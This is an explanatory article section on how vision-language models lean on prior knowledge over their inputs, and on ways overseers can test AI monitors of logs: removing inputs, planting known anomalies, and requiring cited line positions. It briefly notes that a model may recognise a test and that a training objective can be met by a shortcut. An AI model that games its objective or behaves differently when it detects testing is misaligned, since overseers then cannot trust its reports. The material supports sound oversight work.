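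### Training models to depend on the picture

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 300 questions, each with three pictures. One picture fits the usual answer and two contradict it. For example, a question about the shape of a football comes with pictures of a round ball, a cube and a ring. A sentence before the question states the usual fact, in this case that footballs are typically spheres.

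A model that always gives the usual answer gets one picture right and two wrong. Without the pictures, GPT-4o did almost exactly this, scoring 92.3% on questions with usual answers and 0% on questions with unusual answers. With the pictures, it answered 66.2% of the unusual ones correctly, compared with 98.3% for people.

Removing the sentence that stated the usual fact lowered GPT-4o's score on the unusual pictures to 56.0%, perhaps because the sentence had helped the model identify which feature the question was about. Removing it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 35.3% to 41.5%.

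Luo and colleagues also developed a training method called Image-DPO. Ordinary preference training gives a model a better and a worse answer to the same question, and the model may be able to tell them apart without looking at the picture. Image-DPO keeps the question and answer the same and changes the picture instead. One version is good, and the other is blurred, pixelated or edited. Training increases this quantity:

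$$m=\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A\mid\text{good image})}{P_{\text{old}}(A\mid\text{good image})}-\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A\mid\text{corrupted image})}{P_{\text{old}}(A\mid\text{corrupted image})}$$

Here *A* is the answer that fits the good image, "old" is the model before this training, and "new" is the model being trained. Suppose the old model gives *A* a probability of 20% with the good image and 10% with the corrupted one. If training raises the 20% to 40%, *m* goes from 0 to log 2. If it lowers the 10% to 5%, *m* rises by the same amount. The model can therefore meet the training goal by making better use of good images, or just by becoming less likely to give the answer when the image is corrupted.

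Training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the unusual pictures from 29.7% to 34.2%, so at least some of the improvement carried over to clear pictures. Ordinary preference training on similar material raised that score to 31.3%. The score on the usual pictures also rose, from 71.3% to 75.0%. Cambrian-8B improved more on the unusual pictures, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but before training it had often failed to give the one-word answer that the test required, so some of its gain may come from better formatting.

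Training a model on one particular error can help more, but mainly with that error. Alam trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the type of training. They improved less, and less consistently, on the other altered pictures.

Narrow training can also create a new prior. Alam found that training models on board games with either the usual or the reversed rules made them worse at playing by the other set. Models trained on both sets of rules for two games improved at two other games under both sets. A monitor's training data should probably include ordinary logs as well as unusual ones, or the monitor may learn to expect problems in every log.

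Missing inputs may be easier to train for, judging by how seldom GPT-5 invented answers about missing charts after OpenAI's training.

### Removing the input

An overseer who can't retrain a model can still test it, for example by asking for the same report with the file or picture removed. If the model gives the same detailed description, the original description is poor evidence of what the input contained.

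The check reveals less about reports of ordinary inputs. In Luo and colleagues' test, on pictures that fitted the usual answer, GPT-4o scored 91.0% with the picture and 92.3% without it. Its answers would have been nearly the same whether or not it had looked at those pictures. Similarly, a monitor might report "no failed logins" both with and without a log, even if it reads every log it receives.

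Zhao and colleagues tested a finer version of the check, which compares the probability of each word with and without the picture. A word is more suspect if the picture hardly changes its probability. On 50 photographs, the difference in probability was a weak guide to which words named absent objects. Given one such word and one other word, it would identify the false one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among the tenth of words with the least support from the picture, only 1.6% were errors.

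The picture also seemed to matter less as a description went on. For LLaVA-1.5, the average difference fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second. Both runs could also use the words already written, and "a man holding a surfboard" gives a good idea of what else is in the scene, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped using the picture.

### Planting known anomalies

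A better check for a monitor is to change its input in a way that should change its report. An overseer can copy some ordinary logs, add an event such as a deleted backup to each copy, and count how many reports omit it. Running the monitor on the original logs gives the rate of false alarms.

Planting bad logs makes rare events much easier to study. If 1 log in 1,000 is bad, an overseer would need about 50,000 random logs to find 50 bad ones, but could plant 50 in an afternoon. If the monitor misses 5 of them, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. In the earlier example, an all-clear would lower the risk that a log is bad from 1 in 1,000 to between 0.03 and 0.22 in 1,000. If the monitor misses none of the 50, its true miss rate could still be about 6%.

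Those figures apply only to events like the ones planted. Planting obvious anomalies makes the measured miss rate too low, and testers can't plant kinds of problems they haven't thought of. A model may also recognise the test, as Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the classic word lists. Planting many anomalies in one long session could make the monitor expect them, so planted events should be about as rare within each session as real ones.

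Researchers have already tested this approach on pictures, since every altered animal is in effect a planted anomaly. Anthropic has also planted flaws in data and code, and Mythos 5 identified all of them. But a good result on one kind of anomaly is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. GPT-5, for example, did well on Vo and colleagues' altered chess positions but very badly on their altered animals.

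### Requiring a place in the input

An overseer can also require a report to cite a line in the log or a position in the picture for every claim. If the report quotes line 412, a simple program can check that the line exists and contains the quoted words. A reader can then judge whether the line supports the claim.

No single log line can show that there were no failed logins. Instead of accepting that claim from a model, an overseer could ask it to list every login attempt with its line number and result, and have a program check that the list is complete. This is a proposal, and the evidence from pictures supports it only indirectly.

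Marking positions helped models trained to do it, but telling general models to locate each leg barely helped. A model can also attend to the right places and still give the wrong answer. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to every ring of a five-ring Audi logo but answered "four". An overseer can still check a list of positions, whereas a written count of "1, 2, 3, 4" may be as prior-driven as the answer.

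### How the remedies compare with those for people

Several of these remedies resemble ones that psychologists have tried on people, but the situations differ in ways that affect the results.

| Remedy for people | Closest remedy for models | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the illusion before a word list reduces it | Warning that pictures may be altered adds a few points | A person can note the missing word while listening, but a model receives the whole picture at once |
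| Drawings almost halve false recognition | Closer views help some models and hurt others | Drawings improve what people can remember, while a closer view improves what the model can still consult |
| Studying the words again, after a warning, nearly ends the error in young adults | A request to double-check adds 2.7 points | A model that double-checks also has its own first answer in front of it |
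| People who may leave out doubtful answers still report many lures | GPT-5, trained to admit missing inputs, seldom invented answers about missing charts | A false memory can feel real, while a model can check whether it received a chart |
| Asking for the source of a memory often fails with word lists | Marking positions helps models trained to do it | An overseer can check a position in a picture, but not a memory of a voice |

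Contrastive decoding has no close human counterpart, because researchers can't rerun the same person's recall as if that person had never seen the office.

### The cost of trusting the input

A model that gives more weight to its input will also be more easily misled when that input is misleading. Suppose a yellow banana looks slightly blue under coloured light. The model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 with the picture and 0.96 with a distorted copy, leaving 0.2 and 0.04 for "blue". Contrastive decoding with *a* = 1 squares each answer's probability with the picture and divides it by the probability with the distorted copy. "Yellow" scores 0.8²/0.96, about 0.67, and "blue" scores 0.2²/0.04, which is 1. When the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, "blue" has a probability of 0.6, so the wrong answer is now the more likely one.

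Luo and colleagues shrank, blurred or pixelated the pictures in their test. When the original picture fitted the usual answer, GPT-4o scored lower with a degraded version than the 92.3% it scored with no picture. But it may have lost some of those points by rightly answering "unclear", which the scoring would have marked wrong.

The input can also be irrelevant or false. Zhao and colleagues' method lowered a model's score on science questions from 32.0% to 23.3%, apparently because many answers depended on knowledge that wasn't in the picture. GPT-5.2 lost more than half its accuracy when given a plausible but false passage.

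How much a model should rely on its input therefore depends on whether the reader wants a best guess, as the driver with the smeared stop sign does, or an observation, as the inspector does. An overseer can ask for both, but not every model will distinguish between them. The small models that Li and colleagues tested usually preferred the same answer whether they were told to rely on the picture or to ignore it.
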